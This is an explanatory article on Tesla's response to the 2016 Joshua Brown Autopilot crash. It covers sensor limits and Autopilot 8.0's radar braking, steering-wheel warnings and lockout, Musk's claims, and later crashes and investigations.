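# Tesla's response to the Joshua Brown crash: Autopilot 8.0, driver warnings and public statements

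## The crash, and how Autopilot worked in May 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown of Canton, Ohio, the 40-year-old owner of a technology company, died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, and Tesla called the death the first known fatality with the system active. The company responded with public statements about the cause of the crash and the driver's duties, and in September 2016 with software version 8.0, which changed how Autopilot braked and how it warned inattentive drivers.

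Two federal agencies examined the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls for defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. Both depended on Tesla to translate the car's data, because no commercially available tool could read it.

### The collision

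Brown had finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and was driving to his next one in North Carolina. At 4:36 p.m. he was heading east in the right lane of US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median but also ordinary crossings and driveways. A truck coming the other way turned left across the eastbound lanes toward a side road. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the Tesla was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone when it hit the right side of the trailer. The car passed under the trailer, losing its roof, and travelled about 910 feet farther, through two wire fences and a utility pole. Neither Brown nor the car had braked or swerved. The truck driver was unhurt, and the Florida Highway Patrol later cited him for failing to yield.

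The day was clear and the road dry and straight, but a crest west of the intersection limited how far each driver could see. The NTSB calculated a sight distance of 1,132 feet. A car at 74 mph covers that in 10.4 seconds, which was the most time either driver had to see the other and react.

NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) gives a shorter time because it uses a stricter measure, starting from the point where Brown could first see the whole truck and the whole intersection. An investigator marked that point by returning to the site with a rented sedan and a rented truck. From there, Brown would have had about 7 seconds. The investigator also estimated that the truck, if it had stopped in the median as its driver said, needed 6.3 to 7.3 seconds to reach the point of impact. On those figures, the truck was moving for nearly all the time Brown had a full view of it. The truck driver's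 account is shaky, however, because he first told the investigator that he had not seen the Tesla, and later that he had seen it come over the crest and thought he had time to finish the turn.

Nobody established why Brown did not react. The investigator thought a laptop was probably in a mount on the passenger side, but could not determine what, if anything, had distracted Brown.

### What Autopilot was

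Autopilot, as Brown was using it, combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed the car for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this combination as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, which means the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

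In its owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and only with full attention. The software did not enforce this, but it did sort roads into classes. It treated US-27A, which has a center divider, as a "preferred road", meaning one suitable for Autopilot, and accepted cruising speeds of up to 90 mph there. On State Road 24, an undivided road Brown had taken earlier in the trip, it limited him to 5 mph above the speed limit. Autopilot was available on both roads, though the NTSB pointed out that neither was limited-access.

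Brown was an experienced Autopilot user. Tesla had enabled Autosteer in his car through a software download in October 2015. According to NHTSA's account of Tesla's figures, he drove 32,565 miles after that, with Autopilot active for 26,376 of them, or 81 percent. The car had been running version 7.1 of the software since April 2016.

### Why the car did not brake

The Model S also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent frontal collision. Both were switched on, and both worked with or without Autopilot. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) describes the two sensors they used: a single monochrome camera near the rear-view mirror, facing out through the windshield, and a Bosch radar behind the front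 grille. The radar had a range of 525 feet in ideal conditions, a little under five seconds of travel at 74 mph. A Mobileye processor combined the data from both sensors.

When cruise control was on, version 7.1 could brake for an object that the camera had detected in the car's path but could not classify as a vehicle. According to the NTSB, it did so only if the radar also detected the object. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's defect investigation, states the rule more generally, saying that both sensors had to agree before the system started any automatic braking. Such a rule is meant to prevent false alarms, because braking for something harmless, such as an overhead sign, is dangerous at highway speed. However, it also means that the system will not brake if either sensor misses a real obstacle.

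Neither Mobileye's chip nor Tesla's radar was well suited to detecting a trailer from the side. The chip classified objects using a large set of images of vehicles seen from behind, and NHTSA observed that the side of a tractor-trailer would not count as a true target in that set. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, but Brown's crash was a crossing-path collision, in which the trailer was moving across the car's path. Tesla described the same limits in its written answers to the agency, saying it had designed the warning and braking functions for vehicles "moving in the same general direction" and had validated the braking for front-to-rear collisions.

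The car's logs contain no sign that the system identified the truck as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. It is harder to say whether the camera, the radar or both missed it, because the car saved camera frames and a detailed snapshot of sensor data only when a collision warning or emergency braking triggered the recording, and neither occurred in this crash. The images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

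Soon after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. The testers first had each car approach a vehicle that was stopped, moving more slowly or slowing down in the lane ahead. They did this with a human driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with adaptive cruise control and lane centering on together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these runs. Neither car responded effectively in the next tests, in which a realistic artificial vehicle either crossed the car's path or turned left in front of it, as the truck had done at Williston.

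The result fits what the industry already knew. In 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA reported that, in tests, the systems of the time recognized crossing targets "very late or not at all". When the agency later asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers whether this had changed, none described a system from model year 2016 or earlier that was designed to brake for crossing traffic. Tesla's braking was therefore typical for its time. The Mercedes is a fair comparison for braking hardware, but a weaker one for how long a driver could let the car drive itself, which depended on the warnings.

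### The warnings to hold the wheel

A Level 2 system needs an attentive driver, so Tesla checked for one by measuring steering-wheel torque, the slight turning force that hands exert on the wheel. The weight of resting hands was enough to register. If the software detected no torque for a certain time, it started a sequence of warnings.

In version 7.1, the first warning was a message on the instrument panel, "Hold Steering Wheel". Above 45 mph it appeared after 1 to 5 minutes, sooner when the road ahead was clear and later when the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below it appeared only on sufficiently sharp curves. The type of road made no difference. If the driver ignored the message, a chime sounded after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later, according to NHTSA. If the driver still did not respond within 5 seconds, the car began to slow and would eventually stop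 in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.

The driver could end the warning sequence and restart the timer by touching the wheel at any stage, as often as he liked. Version 7.1 had no penalty for repeated warnings, but the September update added one.

The data from Brown's last drive show how this worked in practice. The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was active for 37 of them. In that time, by the NTSB's count, the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the visual warning seven times and went on to the first chime six times. It never reached the second chime. NHTSA, which counted 26 seconds, broke the drive down by the three periods in which Autopilot was on:

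| Period of Autopilot use | Duration | Visual warnings | First chimes | Hands detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 min 58 s | 4 | 3 | 14 s |
| Second | 10 min 17 s | 3 | 3 | 9 s |
| Third, ending in the crash | 6 min 11 s | 0 | 0 | 3 s |

Brown took 16 seconds on average to respond to a warning, almost exactly the delay before the first chime. He seems to have waited for the sound, touched the wheel for a second or two and let go again. The pattern held across three drives on 7 May, when NHTSA counted 36 visual warnings, 21 first chimes and again no second chime. The warnings got his hands back to the wheel each time, but the software could measure only torque on the wheel, which does not show where a driver is looking.

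In the final 6 minutes and 11 seconds, the car gave Brown no warning to hold the wheel, although it detected his hands only once. The long intervals in version 7.1 are part of the reason. Another may be that Brown used the cruise-speed stalk several times in those minutes as he raised his speed from 65 to 74 mph. NHTSA lists the stalk among the inputs that Tesla treated as evidence of an engaged driver. His final speed adjustment, 1 minute and 51 seconds before impact, was the last action the car recorded him taking.

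### Tesla's first public account

Tesla made its first statement, titled "A Tragic Loss", on 30 June 2016, two days after NHTSA opened its investigation. WRAL TechWire, a technology news site, reprinted it in full. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky", so neither had braked. It added that the trailer's height and its position across the road had let the car pass underneath. Tesla argued that the car's crash protection would probably have prevented serious injury if the Model S had hit the front or rear of the trailer.

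In much of the rest, Tesla defended the system. It compared one death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving with one in 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. A single death is too few to establish a rate, and the national figure covers every kind of vehicle and road. The company also wrote that drivers had to accept that Autopilot was in a "public beta phase" before enabling it, that the car told them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched it on, and that the system made "frequent checks" that they were doing so. On Brown's drive, the longest period between alerts in which the system detected no hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

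Tesla explained the crash as a visibility problem, which implicated the camera because a white trailer has little contrast against a bright sky. Reporters also took the explanation to be about the camera. *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), published by the German broadcaster DW the day after Tesla's explanation, reported that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

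The evidence on the light that afternoon gives this account limited support. A motorist who had been driving behind the truck told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem, even though he was heading west, toward the sun. The sun was high behind Brown and, according to NHTSA, lit up whatever was ahead of the Tesla. The camera does not appear to have been blinded either. Tesla told NHTSA that cruise control cancels itself, with a message and a chime, when the camera's visibility is reduced, and on this drive it stayed engaged until the impact. Poor contrast is still possible, since a sunlit white trailer can blend into a pale sky without any glare, and no image from the camera survives to check.

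The failure can be explained without poor contrast, because the camera's set of true targets did not include the side of a trailer, whatever its color or the sky behind it. Tesla's statement also left out the radar, which does not depend on daylight or paint. Version 7.1 needed radar confirmation before it would brake, and Tesla rewrote the radar's role when it changed the braking logic in September.

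## Braking on radar alone, and Musk's claim that it would have saved Brown

On 11 September 2016 Tesla announced that version 8.0 would let the radar start automatic braking by itself. Version 7.1 had required the camera and radar to agree. The company explained the design in a blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016). Tesla had fitted radar to all its cars since October 2014, but only to supplement the camera, and it would now be a "primary control sensor".

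### How the radar braking worked

The main obstacle to braking on radar alone was false alarms. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, whose strength depends heavily on an object's material and shape. Tesla said metal reflects radar like a mirror, people are partly translucent to it, and wood and painted plastic are almost as transparent as glass. A dish-shaped metal surface also amplifies the echo, so a soda can lying with its hollow bottom toward the car can look like a large obstacle. A car that braked for every strong echo would therefore brake for harmless objects, and Tesla warned that needless hard braking could injure people.

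Tesla first got more data out of the same radar by using upgraded driver software from Bosch, the radar's supplier, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* (2016). Version 8.0 could read six times as many radar objects as before, with more information about each. It then combined the radar's snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, into a moving three-dimensional picture. A single snapshot rarely shows whether an object is moving or whether it is just a stray reflection. By comparing several snapshots with the car's speed and expected path, the software could judge whether an object was real and how likely the car was to hit it.

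Overhead objects were harder to handle because when a road rises toward a highway sign or dips under a bridge, the structure appears to lie straight ahead, even though the car will pass beneath it. Tesla wrote that navigation data and GPS heights were too inaccurate to determine whether the car would pass under the structure. By the time the slope changed and the car could detect the clearance, it would be too late to brake.

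Tesla's answer was fleet learning, which used data from all its cars, including those that people were driving by hand. At first the cars would take no action on radar alone. Each car would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add the object and its location to a whitelist of radar objects that the software should not brake for. Because the whitelist was tied to locations, the software might also fail to brake for a real obstacle in the same place, such as a truck stopped under a sign.

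Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone. The braking force would increase with the estimated probability of a collision, reaching full strength at about 99.99 percent. If the estimate was accurate, only one full-force stop in 10,000 would be a false alarm. But such a high threshold delays hard braking, because the estimate rises as the car gets closer.

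The Associated Press reported in *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016) that Tesla would start sending out the update on the night of 21 September. The NTSB dates the fleetwide update to 23 September. Radar braking was to start later, after the cars had collected data, but Tesla's post gave no dates for the later stages.

### Musk's argument

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, discussed the update with reporters on the day of the announcement. Jalopnik's *Tesla Believes Autopilot Update Would Have Saved Driver's Life In Fatal Crash* (2016) quotes his reasoning about Brown's crash, which rests on three premises:

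- The radar "would see a large metal object across the road".
- The object would not be on the whitelist, because there was no road sign there.
- The car brakes for a large object in its path that is not on the whitelist.

Musk concluded that the car would probably have braked and that Brown would very likely have survived. The second conclusion rests on the further assumption that the car would have braked early enough to save him.

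In remarks that Tom's Guide took from The New York Times for *Musk: New Tesla Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver's Life* (2016), Musk said that the software would have rated the probability of an impact as high and that the car "would probably brake". He said it was "very likely" that the update would have saved Brown, but that such things "cannot be said with absolute certainty". He also told reporters that the update "doesn't mean perfect safety", which he called "an impossible goal", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk Says Tesla's New Autopilot Likely Would Have Prevented Death* (2016), a Reuters report.

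Musk was less guarded about the radar. He said Tesla was confident that the radar could detect "anything metallic or dense" and "initiate a braking event". This is a general claim about the system, so it can be checked against later crashes.

When asked whether the change was a response to Brown's death, Musk said he had wanted it since late 2015 but had heard it was impossible. He said he had pushed hard against that view "in the last three or four months", a period that began around the time of the crash.

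### Would the car have braked?

The trailer could reasonably be called a large metal object, but nobody knows whether the radar detected it. Tesla gave US Senate staff two theories in 2016, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic*. Either the camera and the radar both missed the trailer, or the camera missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, perhaps as coming from an overpass or a sign. Musk's argument is stronger if the second theory is right, because version 8.0 was aimed at exactly that error. If the radar detected nothing, removing the need for the camera's agreement would not have helped, and only the improved signal processing could have made a difference.

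The trailer's direction of travel made it a difficult target. Radar directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. When a trailer crosses at nearly a right angle, its own motion barely changes its distance from the car, so it looks much like a fixed object that the car is approaching, such as a sign or bridge. To brake for the trailer, the software would have had to distinguish it from the objects it was learning to ignore.

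The whitelist premise is stronger. A passing truck has no fixed location to put on a list, and the road at Williston did not have the shape that made overhead objects confusing. According to highway data in the NTSB's report, the road sloped down at about 2 percent from the crest to 327 feet beyond the intersection, so there was no dip or rise between the car and the truck.

Musk's third premise skips a step, because an object missing from the whitelist is not necessarily dangerous. A newly dropped soda can would be missing from it too. The software also had to be almost certain of a collision before it braked fully, and Tesla planned to hold back all radar-only braking until it had enough data. Under that plan, a car meeting the same truck on the day of the release would have recorded the event without braking. Musk's claim fits the finished system Tesla expected to have later, and he acknowledged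 that the system would change. Fowler (2016), in *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*, reported that Musk expected the radar to keep improving for several months as Tesla collected data.

The federal investigations offer little direct evidence about version 8.0. NHTSA ran its track tests with crossing vehicles before the update existed. In September 2017, a year after the update, the NTSB wrote that Level 2 systems still could not reliably identify and respond to crossing traffic, and it named Autopilot as a system that could not detect such traffic. However, the NTSB mentioned only the driver interface and the warnings when it summarized the changes in version 8.0, and it reported no braking tests of the new software.

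### What braking could have done at 74 mph

Simple arithmetic shows how much the timing mattered, though it is not a reconstruction of the crash. At 74 mph a car travels 3.3 m between radar snapshots. If it brakes at 0.9 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 62 m to stop and is still moving at about 54 mph after one second. The table gives the speed at which the car would reach the trailer if full braking began at different distances.

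| Distance when full braking begins | Time to impact without braking | Speed on reaching the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 1.9 s | 0 mph |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 33 mph |
| 40 m | 1.2 s | 44 mph |
| 29 m | 0.9 s | 54 mph |
| 20 m | 0.6 s | 61 mph |

The radar's range of about 160 m was long enough for a full stop, but it is less clear when the software could have reliably determined that the truck would block the lane. The NTSB calculated that the car struck the trailer about 45 feet behind the front of the tractor. Assuming the truck was moving at 15 mph, its front crossed the car's path about two seconds before the impact, when the car was 68 m away. To stop in time, the car would have had to reach full braking within about two radar snapshots of that moment. It could have started braking sooner by predicting the truck's path, but with less certainty that the truck would keep moving.

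Tesla's post said that even if the car braked too late to avoid the collision, the impact would be slow enough that serious injuries were unlikely. That is plausible when the front of the car takes the impact, because the front is built to absorb it. But at Williston the trailer passed over the hood and struck the windshield pillars and roof. The NTSB found that the car's headrests stood at least 3.5 inches higher than the trailer's bottom edge. The airbags deployed only when the car hit the utility pole 8.4 seconds after striking the trailer, probably because it had lost too little speed under the trailer to trigger them. Brown died of head injuries from the displaced roof, and possibly from the trailer.

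At 54 mph, the car would still have hit the trailer at the height of the driver's head. One second of braking would have delayed the car by little more than a tenth of a second, too little for the remaining 26 feet of the truck to clear the lane. Side guards can stop a car from sliding under a trailer, but this trailer had none, and the NTSB notes that testers typically try such guards at only 35 mph. Slowing from 74 to 35 mph takes about two seconds of full braking. A modest reduction in speed would therefore have helped Brown much less than it would help a driver about to hit the back of a car. For the update to have "very likely" saved him, the car would have had to stop, or nearly stop, before reaching the trailer.

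### The crash at Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019 a very similar crash tested the general claim about radar. Jeremy Banner, aged 50, was driving a 2018 Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck pulled out of a private driveway and crossed the highway in front of him. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the Tesla was travelling at 69 mph and the truck at about 11 mph. The car went under the trailer, lost its roof and coasted about 1,680 feet, and Banner died. He had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the crash, and neither he nor the car had braked.

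The car had radar, and the trailer was again a large object across the road. The NTSB's brief on the crash (AI Incident Database copy, 2020) attributes the lack of any collision warning or emergency braking to "the system's design limitations". *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that Tesla told the agency it had not designed either function on the Model 3 to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. The company also said that Autopilot's vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck. Under the design Tesla announced in 2016, the car could brake on radar alone, so a vision failure should not have prevented it from braking.

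Tesla's engineers gave similar evidence when Banner's family sued. Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) quotes 2021 testimony from one of them, Chris Payne, that Tesla knew of the potential for cross traffic, but that Autopilot "at the time was not designed to detect that". Another engineer, Nicklas Gustafsson, testified similarly. According to Bloomberg's summary of the testimony, Tesla made no changes to account for crossing traffic in the nearly three years between the two deaths. Tesla maintained that it had been open about this limitation.

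The testimony and Musk's claim could both be true, because software with no function for crossing traffic might still brake for a trailer as a large object in the way. But Tesla's software did not brake for the trailer at Delray Beach. That crash involved a Model 3, a newer car than Brown's with different cameras, so it does not prove that version 8.0 would have failed at Williston. It is still strong evidence against Musk's statement that the radar would detect anything metallic or dense and start braking.

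Two courts drew different conclusions from this history. In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, called the crash "eerily similar" to Brown's, according to Insurance Journal (2023). He wrote that one could reasonably conclude that Tesla, through its chief executive and engineers, was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic. Scott allowed the family to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant for extreme wrongdoing. A Florida appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, wrote for the court that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards, and that the law did not hold Tesla responsible for leaving out technology nobody had yet developed and Tesla had never advertised. The court applied a standard close to that for manslaughter and did not dispute that Autopilot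 failed to respond to the truck.

A later crash involved a car closer in age to Brown's, a 2014 Model S. In February 2023 the car was on Autopilot when it hit a fire truck standing across a lane of Interstate 680 in California, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. It was travelling at about 70 mph, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla built that generation of Autopilot cars with radar, and a parked fire truck fits Musk's description of a large metal object across the road even better than a moving trailer does. Tesla settled the family's lawsuit in September 2026, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026), so no jury decided why the car had failed to stop.

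### Why Tesla dropped radar

Tesla later abandoned radar as a primary sensor. In May 2021 it began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, using a camera-based system called Tesla Vision. A month earlier Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches" Tesla wanted to remove, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). In posts quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot* (2021), he argued that cameras deliver far more data than radar, and that radar had to add enough useful signal to justify the complexity of combining the two.

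Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, made the engineering case for relying on vision alone at a conference in June 2021. Tesla had trained its vision system on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, labeled with the help of radar data and people, and Karpathy said the system now significantly outperformed the earlier approach, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021).

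False braking was apparently part of the reason too. According to a post on the investor forum Futunn, Karpathy said that radar had too little vertical resolution to tell a bridge from a car, so it reported a stationary obstacle and triggered the brakes. The post is weak evidence of his exact words, but it describes the same bridge problem that Tesla set out to solve in 2016, which suggests that the whitelist had not fully solved it.

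When Tesla removed the radar, NHTSA stopped listing the affected cars as having automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning, and Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status, according to Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*. Tesla also temporarily limited Autosteer to 75 mph. False braking continued, although the Futunn post credits Tesla with solving it. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, many of which had no radar.

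Tesla later extended the camera-based system to its other models. Its *2021+ Model X Service Manual* describes the radar heater on those cars as non-functional. By dropping radar, Tesla also gave up the advantage it had stressed in 2016, radar's ability to detect objects through fog and dust. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance package, after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over one of them, a fatal 2023 crash, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

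## Earlier warnings and the lockout

Version 8.0 also changed when drivers were warned to hold the wheel, and a driver who kept ignoring the warnings temporarily lost Autosteer. Tesla planned to phase in radar braking, but the new warning rules applied as soon as an owner installed the update.

### When the warnings came

The NTSB later published how long version 8.0 waited before its first alert on preferred roads. Musk had given reporters slightly different figures in a press call on 11 September 2016, according to Consumer Reports.

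| Speed and traffic | First alert (NTSB) | First alert (Musk) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 mph | None | None |
| 8 to 45 mph | 10 min | About 5 min |
| Above 45 mph, vehicle ahead | 3 min | About 3 min |
| Above 45 mph, no vehicle ahead | 2 min | About 1 min |

Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘nags’ and restrictions under v8.0 software update*, published as the update went out, gave the same times as Musk. These times and the NTSB's could both be right if the shorter ones applied to other kinds of road, since NHTSA wrote that the interval varied with road class. The NTSB's figures are the better guide to US-27A because they are specific to preferred roads and the agency wrote after the release, with Tesla's help. They suggest a modest change at highway speed. The longest wait before a warning fell from 5 minutes in version 7.1 to 3, but the shortest rose from 1 minute to 2.

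The first alert was also easier to notice, because the edge of the instrument panel now pulsed white. The two chimes and the slowing still followed over about 30 seconds. A driver on a clear highway could therefore go two and a half minutes, or about three miles at Brown's speed, without touching the wheel before the car slowed.

### How the lockout worked

A driver lost Autosteer after ignoring one whole sequence of warnings, up to the point where the car slowed, or after receiving three warnings, under what Tesla called its "three strikes and you're out" rule.

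The official accounts disagree about how long the lockout lasted. In the body of its report, the NTSB wrote that Autosteer would be unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car, but in an appendix it wrote that the lockout lasted for the rest of the trip. NHTSA said it lasted for the rest of the drive cycle.

Tesla's own statements strongly suggest that the lockout lasted until the driver parked. According to Electrek's *Transcript* of the press call, Musk said that a driver who ignored the audible alarm "more than 3 times in an hour" would have to park and restart. Tesla likewise wrote in the release notes, which Electrek reprinted, that drivers could not re-engage Autosteer "until parked". The instrument panel displayed "Autosteer Unavailable for the Rest of this Drive", according to Autoblog (2016). Roy (2016), in *Alex Roy Tests Tesla’s Autopilot 8, Part 1*, described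 the same rule after two days of driving around New York. The hour was therefore the period in which the software counted ignored alarms, and the NTSB probably mistook it for the length of the lockout.

Teslarati, a Tesla news site, reported that drivers could clear the lockout by shifting into Park and back into Drive. Before the release, Electrek reported that the lockout would apply only to Autosteer, so a locked-out driver would have to steer but could still use cruise control.

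It is less certain which warnings counted as strikes. The NTSB wrote that any three warnings in a trip were enough for a lockout. Musk spoke of the audible alarm, and Teslarati of three ignored sets of beeps. It is also unclear whether a driver who touched the wheel a second after the chime had "ignored" it, but Musk described drivers who tugged the wheel at every beep as continuously ignoring the warnings. NHTSA wrote that drivers could strike out by failing to respond to the visual cues, which also fits a rule that counted a strike whenever the chime sounded. A chime therefore probably counted as a strike even if the driver responded at once.

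### Musk's reasons

Musk told reporters that Autopilot accidents were "far more likely for expert users" than for beginners. He said experienced drivers grew comfortable with the system, and tugging the wheel each time the car beeped became "an unconscious reflex action". Tesla had seen drivers get half a dozen warnings in an hour, and sometimes as many as ten.

He gave no crash figures to support the comparison. Experts also drive more miles on Autopilot, so they would have more crashes even if each mile were equally safe. But he described a real habit, which Brown had. Brown received 36 visual warnings on the day he died, a little over ten per hour of Autopilot driving, and he let about six an hour continue until the chime sounded.

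Consumer Reports wanted a stricter rule requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Jake Fisher, its director of auto testing, said he was still concerned about how long drivers could let go of the wheel or look away from the road. Some owners, by contrast, felt that Tesla was taking back a feature they had paid for, and a few refused to install the update, according to Electrek.

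A Reuters reporter asked Musk whether the changes would satisfy NHTSA or whether Tesla would have to make them through a formal recall. According to Electrek's *Transcript* (2016), Musk replied that the word "recall" made no sense for an over-the-air update. He added that Tesla had worked out most of the changes with NHTSA and that the agency seemed "pretty happy" with them.

### Brown's last drive under the new rules

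If Brown had behaved the same way and each chime had counted as a strike, version 8.0 would have locked him out before the crash. According to NHTSA's data, three of his six chimes sounded during his first period of Autopilot use, which ended by about 4:20 p.m. The third would have disabled Autosteer at least 16 minutes before he reached the truck. If Musk's "more than 3 times" meant that a fourth chime was necessary, that chime sounded by 4:30, about six minutes before the crash. Even a one-hour lockout would still have been in effect when he crashed at 4:36.

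His two earlier drives that day would have ended the same way. He got nine chimes in 2 hours and 5 minutes on one and six in 1 hour and 20 minutes on the other, so each drive must have included at least three chimes within an hour, however they were spaced.

The lockout would have required Brown to steer. A person steering at 74 mph has to look at the road, and Brown would have had about 7 seconds with the truck in full view. The lockout would not have improved the car's ability to detect the trailer, and cruise control could still have held that speed. Brown could also have cleared the lockout on the way. The car stopped or nearly stopped at about 4:19 and again at about 4:30, and either stop would have given him time to shift into Park and out again.

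However, a driver who knows that the third chime brings a penalty has a reason to respond before it sounds. Brown was able to do that, since he answered 15 of the day's 36 visual warnings before the chime. If he had given the wheel his usual brief touch (1 to 3 seconds, according to Electronic Design) just before each chime instead of after it, he would have received no strikes and kept Autosteer to the end. He would have had to touch the wheel before the visual warning appeared only under the NTSB's version, in which any warning counts.

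In that case, the new intervals would have mattered only if they had produced a warning shortly before the crash. On US-27A, with no vehicle ahead, the first alert was due after 2 minutes. Brown last adjusted the cruise speed 1 minute and 51 seconds before impact. If that reset the timer, the next alert was due nine seconds after he hit the trailer.

Musk's figure of about one minute does not give a much better result. The prompt would have appeared some 50 seconds before impact. At his usual pace, Brown would have touched the wheel 16 seconds later and let go again about half a minute before the crash, long before the truck was in full view. If the stalk did not reset the timer, he would probably have had at least one more prompt in the final six minutes, but the rules would not have ensured that it came near the intersection.

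### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations many countries use, had adopted a much stricter rule for lane-keeping systems, which the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018. The rule required a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and a controlled deactivation after 1 minute. Brown would have had to touch the wheel at least once a minute to keep the automatic steering on under this rule.

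But 15 seconds is still twice as long as Brown had to react to the truck. NHTSA found that most of the Autopilot crashes it reviewed developed in less than 3 or 4 seconds. A hands-off timer rarely goes off at the right moment in such crashes, so it can help only by keeping drivers attentive in general.

The NTSB considered steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is "an inherently visual task" and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. This criticism applied as much to version 8.0 as to 7.1, and also to cars from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that the agency listed as using the same method. The agency pointed to the 2018 Cadillac CT6 as an alternative, which had a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the position of the driver's head.

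A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 supports the NTSB's objection. The driver of a 2017 Model X was using Autopilot and had received two visual alerts and one audible alert, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not in the final six. Measured by steering-wheel torque, he was far more engaged than Brown had been.

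Version 8.0 still stopped the car if the driver never responded to the warnings, Claims Journal (2016) reported. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, called stopping in a travel lane "very troubling" because other vehicles might hit the stationary car. The NTSB had investigated many crashes into slowed or stopped traffic, often near roadworks with plenty of warning signs, and a stopped Tesla would have no such signs. Hart acknowledged that a fast car with an unresponsive driver is dangerous too, and left open which was worse. He thought designers should question the whole arrangement if it had no "graceful exit". The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined his statement.

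NHTSA took a more favorable view. When it closed its defect investigation in January 2017, it wrote that the strikeout feature would "further reinforce the need for driver engagement". This is reasonable as an account of incentives, because the lockout gave drivers a reason to respond to the prompts sooner. But NHTSA offered no measurements of how drivers behaved after the update, which was then four months old. The NTSB also objected that responding to a prompt does not show that a driver is watching the road.

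### Later changes to driver monitoring

Tesla later also used strikes in the test version of Full Self-Driving. A driver who received three strikes could no longer use the system on city streets, and parking did not clear the strikes. The ban lasted until Tesla reset the count, according to Not a Tesla App, a site that follows the company's software. With version 10.8.1 of the test software, Tesla reset every driver's count to zero and raised the limit to five.

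The weaknesses of Autopilot's torque check persisted. AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers found it easy to fool, and that in 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation that examined 322 crashes involving Autopilot. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall covering all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars.

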